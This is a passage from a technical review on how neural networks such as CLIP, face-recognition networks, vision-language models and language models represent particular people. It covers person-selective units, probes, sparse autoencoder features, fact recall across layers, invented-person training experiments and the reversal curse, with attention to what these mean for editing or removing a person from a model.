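To measure how printed text misleads CLIP, Goh and colleagues printed the same text eight times over each of 1,000 photographs, changing 7% to 8% of the pixels. The word "trash" made CLIP choose "waste container" 95% of the time, and "meow" made it label 47% of the pictures as Siamese cats. "Shark" caused the intended error in 62% of cases, and dollar signs did so in 36%. They tested objects and animals rather than people, but printing someone else's name across a face would presumably cause the same kind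 of error.

### Networks that learn only from faces

Face-recognition networks learn from many pictures of each person, with labels that indicate only which pictures show the same person. *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification* (Parde, Hill and colleagues, 2020) examined how the 512 units in the next-to-last layer of one such network responded to 22,357 pictures of 3,531 people. Because the layer had fewer units than there were people, it could not use a local code, with a separate unit for each person, but it could still use a sparse code, with a few units active for each person.

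They kept random subsets of the units and measured how well the network could still tell people apart. They used the area under the curve, as Quian Quiroga and colleagues did for the Aniston neuron. Here it is the probability that two pictures of one person get a higher similarity score than pictures of two different people. The area was close to 1 with all 512 units, 0.95 with 16, 0.80 with four and 0.72 with two. Which units they kept made little difference.

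An area of 0.95 still leaves many wrong candidates when the aim is to name someone. About 5% of the other 3,530 people, or roughly 175, would look more like the person in a picture than another picture of that person does. But 16 random units would do much worse if each responded to only a few people, because most people would then activate none of them.

Parde and colleagues also found that the units' responses were nearly uncorrelated. Each unit therefore adds different information, which rules out the possibility that the units survived this treatment because they were copies of one another. On average, differences between people accounted for 69% of the variation in a unit's activation, and no unit fell below 65%. With only about six pictures per person, chance alone would produce about 16%, so every unit carries a good deal of information about identity. Gender accounted for less than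 1% of a typical unit's variation, yet all the units together predicted it correctly 91% of the time. Parde and colleagues conclude that the meaning lies in directions across many units, and that single units mix several kinds of information.

For an editor, this is the two-unit code from the first section on a larger scale, and deleting one unit would slightly blur everybody.

Comparisons with the brain also rely on combinations of units. Parde and colleagues cite work in which weighted combinations of units from an object-recognition network reproduced the responses of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the primate visual system. The face map that Cao and colleagues used also came from a network's combined activations. Neither result matches single units to single neurons, so neither suggests that a face network contains a unit like the Aniston cell.

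### Why captions might produce different units

Face labels show only which pictures contain the same face. Training on them rewards a network for separating Trump from everyone else, including Pence, but not for connecting Trump's face with a red hat or the letters of his name. Captions connect these things because a caption that mentions Trump may accompany a portrait, a cartoon or a crowd in red hats. One unit that responds to all three helps the network match each picture to its caption. Goh and colleagues point out that language models tend to learn features for topics, so an image network trained to match text would benefit from developing visual versions of them.

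This explanation is plausible, but the two studies don't establish it. The networks differed in design as well as training, and neither team trained the same network both ways. The methods also differed, since Goh and colleagues searched thousands of units for striking cases, while Parde and colleagues measured averages over thousands of people. The contrast is only partial, because CLIP also represents most people through combinations of units.

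### From a face to a name

CLIP can only score how well a picture and a text match, but a vision-language model can answer questions. Developers often build such a model by connecting an image network such as CLIP's to a language model. A small adapter turns the image network's output into vectors that the language model processes alongside the words of the question. To name the wife of a man in a photograph, the model has to identify him and then retrieve a fact that it probably learned from text.

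Some units in the language model take part in the first step. Schwettmann and colleagues (2023), as summarized in *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026), found units in a text-only language model that turned image features into the matching words. Ablating those units changed the model's captions. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports units that respond to both pictures of a thing, such as doughnuts, and words for it. These units represent concepts in general, and neither result establishes that there is a unit for a particular person.

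Vision-language models seem to match faces better when they can name them, even when the task doesn't require a name. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models which of four faces matched a reference face in a different pose and setting. The smallest version of Qwen3-VL, an open model, was right 77% of the time for celebrities it could recognize and 41% for computer-generated strangers. The largest version tested scored 84% and 66%. Shahgir and colleagues argue that the models convert faces into names and compare the names, and do badly when they have no name to use.

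They also compared the model's internal vectors for the faces without asking it for an answer. In the small version, this comparison picked the right face 97% of the time for celebrities and 71% for strangers, so the model had information about strangers' faces that it failed to use. In the larger version, the figures were 93% and 74%, about the same gap as in the model's answers. Much of the larger version's advantage with celebrities may therefore come from better visual representations of familiar faces rather than from the names.

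General-purpose models are worse than specialized face-recognition networks at identifying people. In *Parametric Multimodal User Memory* (2026), a vision-language model's image vectors had a recall of 0.54 when matching faces across different ages, compared with 0.81 for the face-recognition network ArcFace.

### From a name to a fact

A model may recognize someone and know a fact about them, but still fail to connect the two. In *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built a set of 15,395 pictures, of which 64% showed celebrities and the rest showed landmarks, paintings and logos. They first asked each model to name the subject and kept only the cases it got right. They then asked each factual question twice, once with the subject's name and once with the picture.

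| Model | Subjects identified | Correct from name | Correct from picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 925 | 45% | 28% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 1,286 | 66% | 53% |
| Qwen2-VL | 3,143 | 48% | 43% |

When Cohen and colleagues asked for the subject's spouse, parent or child, the models often gave the subject's own name. The researchers suspect that identifying the subject takes so many layers that too few remain to find the fact.

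One experiment tested when LLaVA-1.5-7B identifies what is in a picture. It ran the model on two pictures and, at a chosen layer, replaced the vectors for the first picture with those for the second. When the replacement came before about layer 20 of 32, the model named the person or thing in the second picture. With later replacements it still named the one in the first, so by then the identity had already moved from the image positions to the word positions.

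Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, connect the delay to where language models retrieve facts. In the language models they studied, early MLP layers do much of the retrieval at the positions of a name. In LLaVA-style models, a picture produces a recognizable identity only in the middle or late layers, after the vectors have passed the layers that would have used it. Venhoff and colleagues took questions that the original language model got right and the vision-language model got wrong, and copied the language model's early MLP outputs into the vision-language model. This corrected 35% of the answers, compared with 16% when they copied the same outputs to random positions, so the delay explains only part of the problem.

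Eleven of the 14 models that Venhoff and colleagues tested recalled fewer facts from pictures than from text, but Gemma 3 showed no loss and the largest Qwen2.5-VL did slightly better from pictures. Both families had much more training on images. In the two smaller Gemma and Qwen models that the team examined closely, the identity was readable from the first layers. However, the team trained these readouts on everyday object categories, so faces could become readable at different layers.

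The two routes could matter for editing. If someone edited the early layers that process Obama's name to change the model's answer about who his spouse is, a LLaVA-style model might give the new answer when asked about him by name and the old answer when asked about his photograph.

Letting the model write out its reasoning often helps, because it can write the name and then recall facts from it in the usual way. This raised Pixtral-12B's score from 36% to 48% in Venhoff and colleagues' test and closed its gap. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (2025) objects that a model can then retrieve facts only about the things it mentioned when describing the picture.

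### Where newer models fail

In *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied four recent models that reason before answering. They found that, on average, 76% of the wrong answers came from misidentifying the subject. Supplying the name fixed 85% of those, or about 65% of all errors. Adding a distinctive detail to the model's reasoning, such as the keys that identify Saint Peter in a painting, raised recognition by 13 percentage points, while adding a general description of the picture raised it by only two. This suggests that associations like those that activate CLIP's Trump unit still help models find a name.

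Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, got a different result with four somewhat older models. On questions from Cohen and colleagues' dataset, the models failed to recognize the subject in 9% to 23% of cases. In another 14% to 21%, they recognized the subject but could answer only when the question included the name. In the largest group, about 37%, they got the fact wrong even with the name.

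The newer models may know more facts, but the tests also differed. Vo and colleagues counted a subject as recognized if the model said yes to the right name and no to three random ones. That is easier than coming up with the name, so they would count some of what Min and colleagues call failed recognition as a later failure. Both sets of questions include things other than people.

Sometimes a model relies on facts it has learned about a person when it should rely on the picture. In *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats*, Imgrund, Hanfeld and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate people's ages from photographs. Gemma 3 gave 50 for a photograph of Will Smith at 32, an answer closer to his age when the model's training data ended. Adding heavy visual noise didn't change that estimate, but it changed the estimate for a stranger from 25 to 60.

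Imgrund and colleagues reduced the effect by shifting activations in the first half of the model toward those that unfamiliar faces produce. This lowered the average error in age by 11%, and by 25% in the best case. The model then relies less on who the person is, but its weights don't change, so whatever it has stored about Smith remains.

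## What activations show as a language model reads a name

To complete "Barack Obama's wife is", a language model has to identify the man, retrieve information about him and select his wife's name. Researchers who have recorded and interrupted activations during tasks like this mostly describe three steps. Early layers combine the tokens of the name into a representation of one person. MLP layers then add many attributes of that person at the last token of the name. Finally, attention in later layers moves the relevant attribute to the end of the prompt. The evidence comes mainly from small open models and short factual sentences, and models differ in how much each kind of layer contributes.

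### Joining the tokens of a name

Suppose the model reads the prompt as the tokens "Barack", "Obama", "'s", "wife" and "is". Attention brings in information only from earlier positions, so the vector at "Barack" can't reflect the surname. "Obama" is the first position where the model has the whole name.

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) found that when a model joins the tokens of a name, the separate tokens become harder to identify from its activations. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers based on dot products, to use the activations at one position to identify the token there and the ones just before it. They tested the probes on 5,063 factual prompts that Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, completed correctly. At the last token of a subject such as "Star Wars", accuracy fell sharply within the early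 layers, for both "Wars" and "Star". Other tokens showed no such drop. Feucht and colleagues suggest that a representation of the film overwrites the separate words.

The new vector can stand in for the whole expression. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) studied words that the model had split into several tokens. They took the vector at a word's last token and inserted it into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, Llama-2-7B wrote the full word 64% of the time, although it had never received such a vector as input. For 23% of the words, no layer's vector worked. The test used ordinary words, and the names of rarely mentioned people might fail more often.

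In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind led by Neel Nanda traced the process for people. They asked Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 32 layers, which sport each of 1,500 athletes played, out of baseball, basketball and American football. Attention in the first two layers copies the earlier parts of the name to its last token. For athletes with two-token names, the team could replace this stage with the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the last name, with a modest loss of accuracy.

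A sum alone can't identify a person, though. Suppose a later step scores how likely someone is to be an actor by taking the dot product of the summed vector with some direction $w$:

$$s(\text{first}, \text{last}) = w \cdot f(\text{first}) + w \cdot g(\text{last})$$

Then, whatever $w$ is,

$$s(\text{Will, Smith}) + s(\text{Adam, Driver}) = s(\text{Adam, Smith}) + s(\text{Will, Driver})$$

because both sides add up the same four terms. If the two actors on the left get high scores, then Adam Smith the economist or the nonexistent Will Driver must get one too. An MLP unit avoids this problem because its function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero. If "Will" and "Smith" each add 1 to the unit's input and its constant $b$ is −1.5, the unit's activation is 0.5 when both names are present and zero when only one is.

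### Adding what the model associates with the person

In Pythia, this happens mostly in MLP layers 2 to 6. By layer 6, the team could read an athlete's sport from the vector at the name's last token with about 90% accuracy. Accuracy dropped only a little when they gave the model the name with no other text, so the model retrieves the sport even without a question about it. The name also comes before the question in the Obama prompt.

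The team acknowledges a bias in the test. They started with several thousand athletes and kept only those for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%, so the sample may include some lucky guesses. They also could not explain how individual units carry out the lookup, which takes several layers.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, had already studied a wider range of subjects in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts that each model completed correctly. At each layer, they decoded the vector at the last name token as if it were the model's final output, scoring every token in the vocabulary, and kept the top 50. For the quarterback Joe Montana, GPT-J's top tokens included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired".

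Geva and colleagues then counted how many of the 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, ignoring common words. The share rose to nearly 50% in the upper layers. Averaging the input vectors of the name's tokens gave only 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J, so most of the associations came from later processing. To find the source, they set the MLP or attention outputs of ten consecutive layers to zero at the last name token. In GPT-2, zeroing the early MLP outputs cut the share by about 88%, while zeroing attention cut it by less than 30%. Earlier work with causal tracing, another way of locating facts, had pointed to the middle MLP layers, so the lookup probably involves both early and middle MLP layers.

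The measure is lenient because it counts any uncommon word from a Wikipedia paragraph. GPT-2's top tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The MLP layers evidently add loose associations along with facts.

### Moving the requested fact to the end

The model predicts the answer at "is", but the information about Obama is three positions back. Geva and colleagues tested how that information reaches the last position by blocking attention from there to other parts of the prompt, several layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject's name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt in earlier layers lowered it by 35% to 45%. For the Obama prompt, this suggests that the model first moves information about "wife" to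 "is", then uses it to extract the right association from "Obama".

In 68% of GPT-2's answers, at least one attention layer produced an output whose top-ranked token was the model's final answer, compared with 31% for MLP layers. In the vector at the subject's name, that answer ranked only about 1,000th on average, so attention must do more than copy the most prominent association. In about 30% of the cases where attention produced the answer, the weights of one attention head (one of several parallel units in an attention layer) encoded the link between subject and answer. Editing only the MLP layers would leave that link in place.

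In Pythia, the extraction was very simple. The Google DeepMind team combined the weights of a single attention head in layer 16 with the model's output weights for the three sports, then replaced everything the model does from that layer on with the result. Accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%.

These heads respond less to the question than this account implies. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) reports that they extract an athlete's sport even when the prompt asks for something else. The question seems to separately raise the scores of all sports. Similarly, if the prompt asks about Obama's wife, some heads might raise the scores of both "Hawaii" and "Michelle", while the word "wife" raises the scores of women's names, so that only "Michelle" gets both increases.

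The roles of MLP layers and attention also vary between model families. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early MLP layers are key to recalling facts in GPT-style models, but Qwen models depend more on attention. Yona and colleagues nevertheless matched a single MLP unit to Obama in a Qwen model. Both findings could be right if the unit helps identify Obama and attention supplies more of the facts about him.

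### What probes can and can't show

A linear probe for a personal attribute takes the vector $h$ at the last token of the name and computes $w \cdot h + b$. For a numerical attribute, such as year of birth or death, the result is the probe's estimate. For a category, such as an athlete's sport, the probe computes one score for each option. Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ on some people's names and test them on other people's names.

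A probe has to be tested on people it wasn't trained on. Each vector in Pythia-2.8B's residual stream has 2,560 numbers, and the Google DeepMind study has only 1,500 athletes, so a probe trained on all of them could almost certainly reproduce their sport labels even if someone had shuffled those labels at random. The study's single-head classifier avoids this problem because its weights come from the model and need no training.

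First names go in and out of fashion, so even on new people, a probe might estimate a year of birth from "Mildred" or "Jayden" without any information about the particular person. Kaplan and colleagues checked for a similar shortcut when they trained a classifier to tell real words from shuffled pieces of words. It was right up to 89% of the time at a word's last token but only 61% at the token before. If it had relied only on which pieces often occur together, it should have done well at both.

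A linear probe can also fail when the information is present. Feucht and colleagues' probes failed to identify the tokens in split words as well as in names. Yet in the same model, Kaplan and colleagues could often recover every token of a split word from the vector at its last position, so the vector must have contained that information in a form that a linear probe missed.

A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. Suppose two numbers in the residual stream are each 1 for basketball players and −1 for everyone else, but later layers use only the first. A probe that uses the second would be perfectly accurate, but changing that number would never change the model's answer. Something like this may have happened in the vision-language models that Shahgir and colleagues tested, whose internal vectors distinguished strangers' faces better than their answers did.

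The Google DeepMind team recommends testing whether a model uses a direction by replacing the part of an athlete's vector that a probe reads with the same part from another athlete's vector, then checking whether the model's answer changes.

Single units need the same check, as Arora and colleagues found with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, picked 23 units with especially meaningful descriptions from the 257 that contributed strongly to the answer, and sorted those 23 into six groups. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of a different state. But changing the group for the general concept of a state did not alter the model's top answer, even though its units had equally clear descriptions. Goel, Kauvar and Turner report in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) that a feature's connections to later parts of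 the model help predict whether changing it will affect behavior.

### Person features from sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what researchers train it to find, but they can train a sparse autoencoder without a list of people or attributes. Some of the directions it finds, called features, seem to stand for people. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogs features, lists one from layer 12 of Gemma-2B-IT, a small Google model, with the label "mentions of the name 'Donald Trump'". The feature is one of 16,384 in its autoencoder, and another language model wrote its label.

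Two GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia show why the layer matters. One, from layer 5, raises the scores of "Trump", "Donald", "supporters" and "impeachment". It raises the score of "care" most, presumably because of the word "Trumpcare". The other raises the scores of "Donald", "Trump", "Hillary" and "Bernie". It comes from the vectors that enter the first block, before attention has moved any information between positions, so it can depend only on a single token and its position in the text. It might respond to "Donald", but it can't use the surrounding words to identify which Donald is meant.

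A label and a list of associated words are weak evidence for person features. They don't show whether the Gemma feature responds to "the 45th president", or whether it stays inactive for Melania Trump.

### Learned features or the model's own units?

Researchers disagree about whether they need sparse autoencoders to describe a model. Anthropic (2025) described its approach as finding interpretable features, then working out how they interact. The main reason for not starting with units was that most looked too polysemantic to interpret. But in the capitals experiment, Arora and colleagues changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 questions by adjusting a single unit.

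*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further and argues that the field misread its best-known examples of polysemantic units. In newer models, a unit's activation is the product of two numbers and can be strongly negative as well as positive, so Cammarata counts each unit's positive and negative directions separately. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these directions had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started in 2023 could interpret only about 1.7% of units by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

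The 90% figure depends on how many weak activations the auditor includes and what counts as one job. A Trump unit responds weakly to MAGA hats and people related to him, as Goh and colleagues also found in CLIP, and a Titanic unit responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata thinks these responses grow out of a unit's original one during training. For example, one unit that first detected "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Knowing this history makes a unit easier to understand, but no easier to use for an edit to one person.

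*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), tests the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many small MLP networks, or experts. Setting the weakest 92% of unit activations in those experts to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of units, and a second model used these to distinguish passages that activated a unit from random text with 95% accuracy. Comparing against random text is a weak test of selectivity, because the description "American politicians" would probably pass even for a unit that responds only to Obama.

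The strongest reply so far is a pseudonymous post, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026). It points out that the sparsity results come from one model, and measures how many units each of 23 models must keep per token under the same 2.9% limit. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of units kept falls from 38% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest, but the number kept rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. Tigges and colleagues had also left untouched one expert that processes every token. With that expert included, their model needs 12% of its active units, compared with the 8% they kept.

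Many of those units probably handle grammar or the topic of the text, so the totals don't measure how many a model uses to represent Obama. But they show that units can each have a clear job without forming a local code. A model could represent him through hundreds of units that respond to things like presidents, lawyers or Hawaii, and each of those units would also help represent other people. Shone and Dunlap (2026) find something similar for facts in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. A unit contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer, but making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many units.

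The two camps may also be describing different parts of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the MLP units. This is partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, researchers might need a sparse autoencoder to find Obama's direction in the stream but could directly read the MLP units that write to it.

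Researchers continue to pursue both approaches. Anthropic was still developing sparse autoencoders in June 2026. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested units as practical tools in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They found that units usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples, but steer a model's behavior about as well as trained methods.

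Even a unit with a clear output may represent a name rather than a person. Shone and Dunlap describe a unit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that adds "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is John, the writer of the fourth Gospel.

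## Training experiments with invented people

Researchers train models on invented people so that they know exactly what the training data contains. They write every sentence about each person, so they know which sentences the model was trained on, how often and in what order. With a real person such as Obama, nobody outside a few companies can check which sentences a commercial model learned from. If a model gives his birthplace correctly, it may have extracted the fact from a biography or memorized the same question and answer from a quiz site. The TOFU benchmark, which tests methods for removing people from a model, uses invented authors for the same reason.

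### Facts that a model can recite but not use

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people. Each had a random name, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and worked in the city where the employer had its headquarters. Each biography had six sentences, one per fact, and each sentence was based on one of about 50 templates. The person's name appeared only in the first sentence.

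The researchers trained a small language model from scratch on the biographies. They then trained it further, or fine-tuned it, on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on questions about the other half. The model had seen no questions about these people before the test, so it had to rely on what it had learned from their biographies.

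With one biography per person, the model could recite the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions. More than half of its correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name. A model five times larger, trained on every biography 1,350 times, also failed. Varying the text made a large difference:

| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
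|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, reworded but in the same order | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, reworded and in different orders | 96.6% |

A model can also learn to answer questions about people without varied text. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions about half of the people into the training text from the start, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even though each person had only one biography.

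### Whether facts attach to the name

To see where the model stored the facts, Allen-Zhu and Li trained nearly linear probes on its last layer just before each of the six facts in a biography. When each person had a single biography, a probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The model had apparently learned something like "the person who was born on October 2, 1996 and went to MIT works for Meta", which doesn't help it answer a question that gives only the name. When each person had five varied and shuffled biographies, the probes could read all six facts before the text stated any of them. Probes that received only the name showed the same pattern, and their accuracy closely tracked the model's accuracy on questions.

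A model can also link one fact about a person to another. In one set of biographies, the birth date always came before the birth city, while the wording and the order of the other facts varied. The probe predicted the city much more accurately once the date had appeared.

The studies in the previous section found a person's attributes at the last token of the name, but they mostly tested well-known people whom the model could already answer questions about. A model may store information differently for someone who appears on a single web page. An edit that changed only what the model retrieves from that person's name could then leave the information in place, and the model might still recite the page.

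Varied biographies of some people can also improve a model's accuracy on others. When Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, accuracy on people with one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, though the text about those people was unchanged. The probes showed that the model now tied the facts about them more closely to their names. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books instead did not help, so the benefit seems to require biographies of a similar form.

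### How a model learns new people

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) followed this kind of learning step by step in *How do language models learn facts?* They reworded each person's biography every time it appeared in training, and tested the models with wordings never used for that person.

A model that knows nothing about individuals can still learn how common each answer is. Its lowest possible average loss when predicting birthplaces is the entropy

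$$H = -\sum_c p(c)\log p(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of people born in city $c$. With 200 equally common cities, this is $\log 200 \approx 5.3$. A lower loss means that the model has learned something about particular people.

The models reached this baseline quickly, then stopped improving for a time that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. They began to learn who was born where only after this plateau. During the plateau, attention was learning to connect the position of the answer to the name. To test whether this was causing the plateau, Zucchet and colleagues imposed a trained model's attention patterns on a new model, and the plateau disappeared. They argue that until attention makes this connection, little of the training signal from a wrong birthplace reaches the layers that process the name. Making some people appear more often than others also shortened the plateau,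 which may partly explain why celebrities helped in the earlier experiment.

When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a trained model on new people, it forgot much of what it had learned about the original ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial forgetting. Attention patterns barely changed, and a small MLP network with no attention behaved similarly on a toy task, so the forgetting was probably caused by changes in the MLP layers.

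A calculation by Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, shows how this can happen. Suppose an MLP layer represents Obama as $a = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$ and Aniston as $b = \sum_i \beta_i v_i$, where $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ are the activations of unit $i$ for each of them and $v_i$ is the vector that the unit writes. If a training step of size $\eta$ adjusts these vectors to reduce an error $L$ about Aniston alone, the two representations change by

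$$\Delta b = -\eta\,\lVert\beta\rVert^2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}, \qquad \Delta a = -\eta\,(\alpha\cdot\beta)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}$$

In the four-unit sparse code from the first section, Obama is (1, 1, 0, 0) and Aniston is (0, 1, 1, 0). Since $\alpha\cdot\beta = 1$ and $\lVert\beta\rVert^2 = 2$, Obama's representation moves half as far as Aniston's. Messi's representation, (1, 0, 0, 1), shares no active units with Aniston's, so it does not move. Wang and Sun point out that the overlap depends partly on spelling, so training a model on one person may disturb what it has stored about someone with a similar name.

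### The reversal curse

A model trained on "A is B" often cannot produce A when given B. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts that gave an invented celebrity's name first, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and 30 others that gave the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept the same order. They then asked about the facts in both directions, with these results for the largest version:

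| Order in training | Correct in the same order | Correct in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Given a description, the model assigned the correct name no more probability than a random name from the training set, so it hadn't learned even a weak link in the reverse direction. Berglund and colleagues also included 30 facts in both orders to teach the model that such statements are reversible, but neither this nor using larger models helped. They report that Allen-Zhu and Li found the same failure in models trained from scratch. But a model such as GPT-4 can easily reverse "A is B" when the statement is in the prompt, so the problem is with facts stored in the weights.

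Berglund and colleagues then tested GPT-4 on real people. They asked it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it was right 79% of the time, which gave them 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they gave it the parent in each pair and asked for the child, it was right for only 33% of the pairs, even though they counted one correct answer in ten attempts as a success. For example, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son.

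This second test is less conclusive. The researchers didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data, and they kept only pairs for which it had already answered correctly in one direction. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about private individuals. However, Llama-1 models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

### Why the reverse is missing

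Most language models learn by predicting the next token. Training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" teaches a model to predict her name from his, but not his from hers. Berglund and colleagues suggest that this adds information about her to the model's representation of him and leaves its representation of her unchanged. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a simplified one-layer transformer. After training in one direction, the correct answer to a reversed question gets exactly the same score as every other candidate of the same kind.

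Transformers can learn to reverse facts under the right conditions. Wang and Sun replaced each name with a single symbol, so that each person had one fixed input vector. They trained models on facts in both directions for some people and in one direction for others, then tested the missing direction. The models scored between 0.81 and 0.98 on a measure that equals 1 if the correct answer always ranks first. With ordinary names, a model represents the person in its lower layers after joining the name's tokens, and again in its upper layers when it is about to write the name. Wang and Sun argue that the model fails to treat these as representations of the same person.

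Ma and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on 100 invented couples and added statements that seem to add no information, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". Accuracy on reversed questions rose from almost zero to about 50%. Accuracy was close to 100% when the names were single-token numbers, but 10% when each name had three tokens.

Other remedies train the model in both directions. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on both ordinary text and reversed text in which names kept their normal word order. Masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a sentence, are better at recalling facts in the reverse of the direction they were taught. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and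 colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models to name a child when given the parent. The diffusion model LLaDA-8B then got 77% right when naming the child and 48% when naming the parent, while Qwen-3.5-4B, a conventional model, got 99% and 3%.

A model that gives better answers may still lack a single record of the fact. In the one-layer diffusion model that Jeon and colleagues analyze, a number $Y_{A,B}$ measures how strongly the presence of B supports the answer A. Learning to fill in "[blank]'s child is Bob" strengthens the link from Bob to Alice, $Y_{A,B}$, which the model can use again for "Bob's parent is [blank]". The link from Alice to Bob is a different number, $Y_{B,A}$, which the model learns when Bob's name is the hidden word.

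*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) reports signs of the same separation in larger models. Training with hidden words raised Gemma-3 4B's accuracy on reversed facts about invented celebrities from near zero to 45%, but accuracy was zero if the answer to the reversed question was never one of the hidden words. The models' internal representations of a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear probe could not distinguish such pairs from pairs of unrelated facts. Some distance is expected because the two questions have different answers, and a linear probe could miss a more complicated connection. Still, the simplest interpretation is that the models had learned two separate associations.

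### What one-way associations mean for editing

Editing a model so that it names a different wife for Barack Obama may change only the association that starts from his name. The model could still name him when asked who Michelle Obama's husband is. Berglund and colleagues cite an early editing method with this limitation, and *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in a later benchmark, BAKE. An editor would therefore need to find and change both directions of the association, then test each separately.

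Removing a person is harder because the number of associations grows with the number of facts. Deleting everything a model retrieves from Obama's name might not stop it from answering "Who was the 44th president?" with "Barack Obama". The biography experiments also raise the possibility that some facts are linked to each other but not directly to the name.

### From small models to large ones

Large models trained on most of the internet have often seen well-known facts in both orders, which hides the reversal curse. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, not all of them about people. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could complete 95% to 98% of the facts when given the original text leading up to them, but without reasoning first, they failed to answer questions reliably about 25% to 33% of the facts. Models did worse on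 reversed questions unless they could choose from a list of answers. When allowed to reason, they recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that the reverse facts are usually present but hard to access. One-way associations could also explain much of what they found. A model asked to pick Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son from a list that includes Tom Cruise can retrieve the name of Cruise's mother and check that it matches. A model that reasons can suggest candidates itself and check each one in the direction it has learned. If models do this, editing the forward association could also change some reversed answers, but only those the model reaches this way.

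Invented biographies also lack much of what makes information about real people difficult to edit. Most of the facts in them are independent of one another, whereas Obama's career, family and home are connected in thousands of documents. Allen-Zhu and Li mainly used models with 124 million to 302 million parameters, though they report similar results with a billion parameters and 20 million people. Zucchet and colleagues used an even smaller model, with 44 million parameters outside its token vectors, and added whole groups of new people at once. We therefore can't infer from their results how much damage a correction about one person would do in a model thousands of times larger.

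## Switching person-selective units off and on in language models

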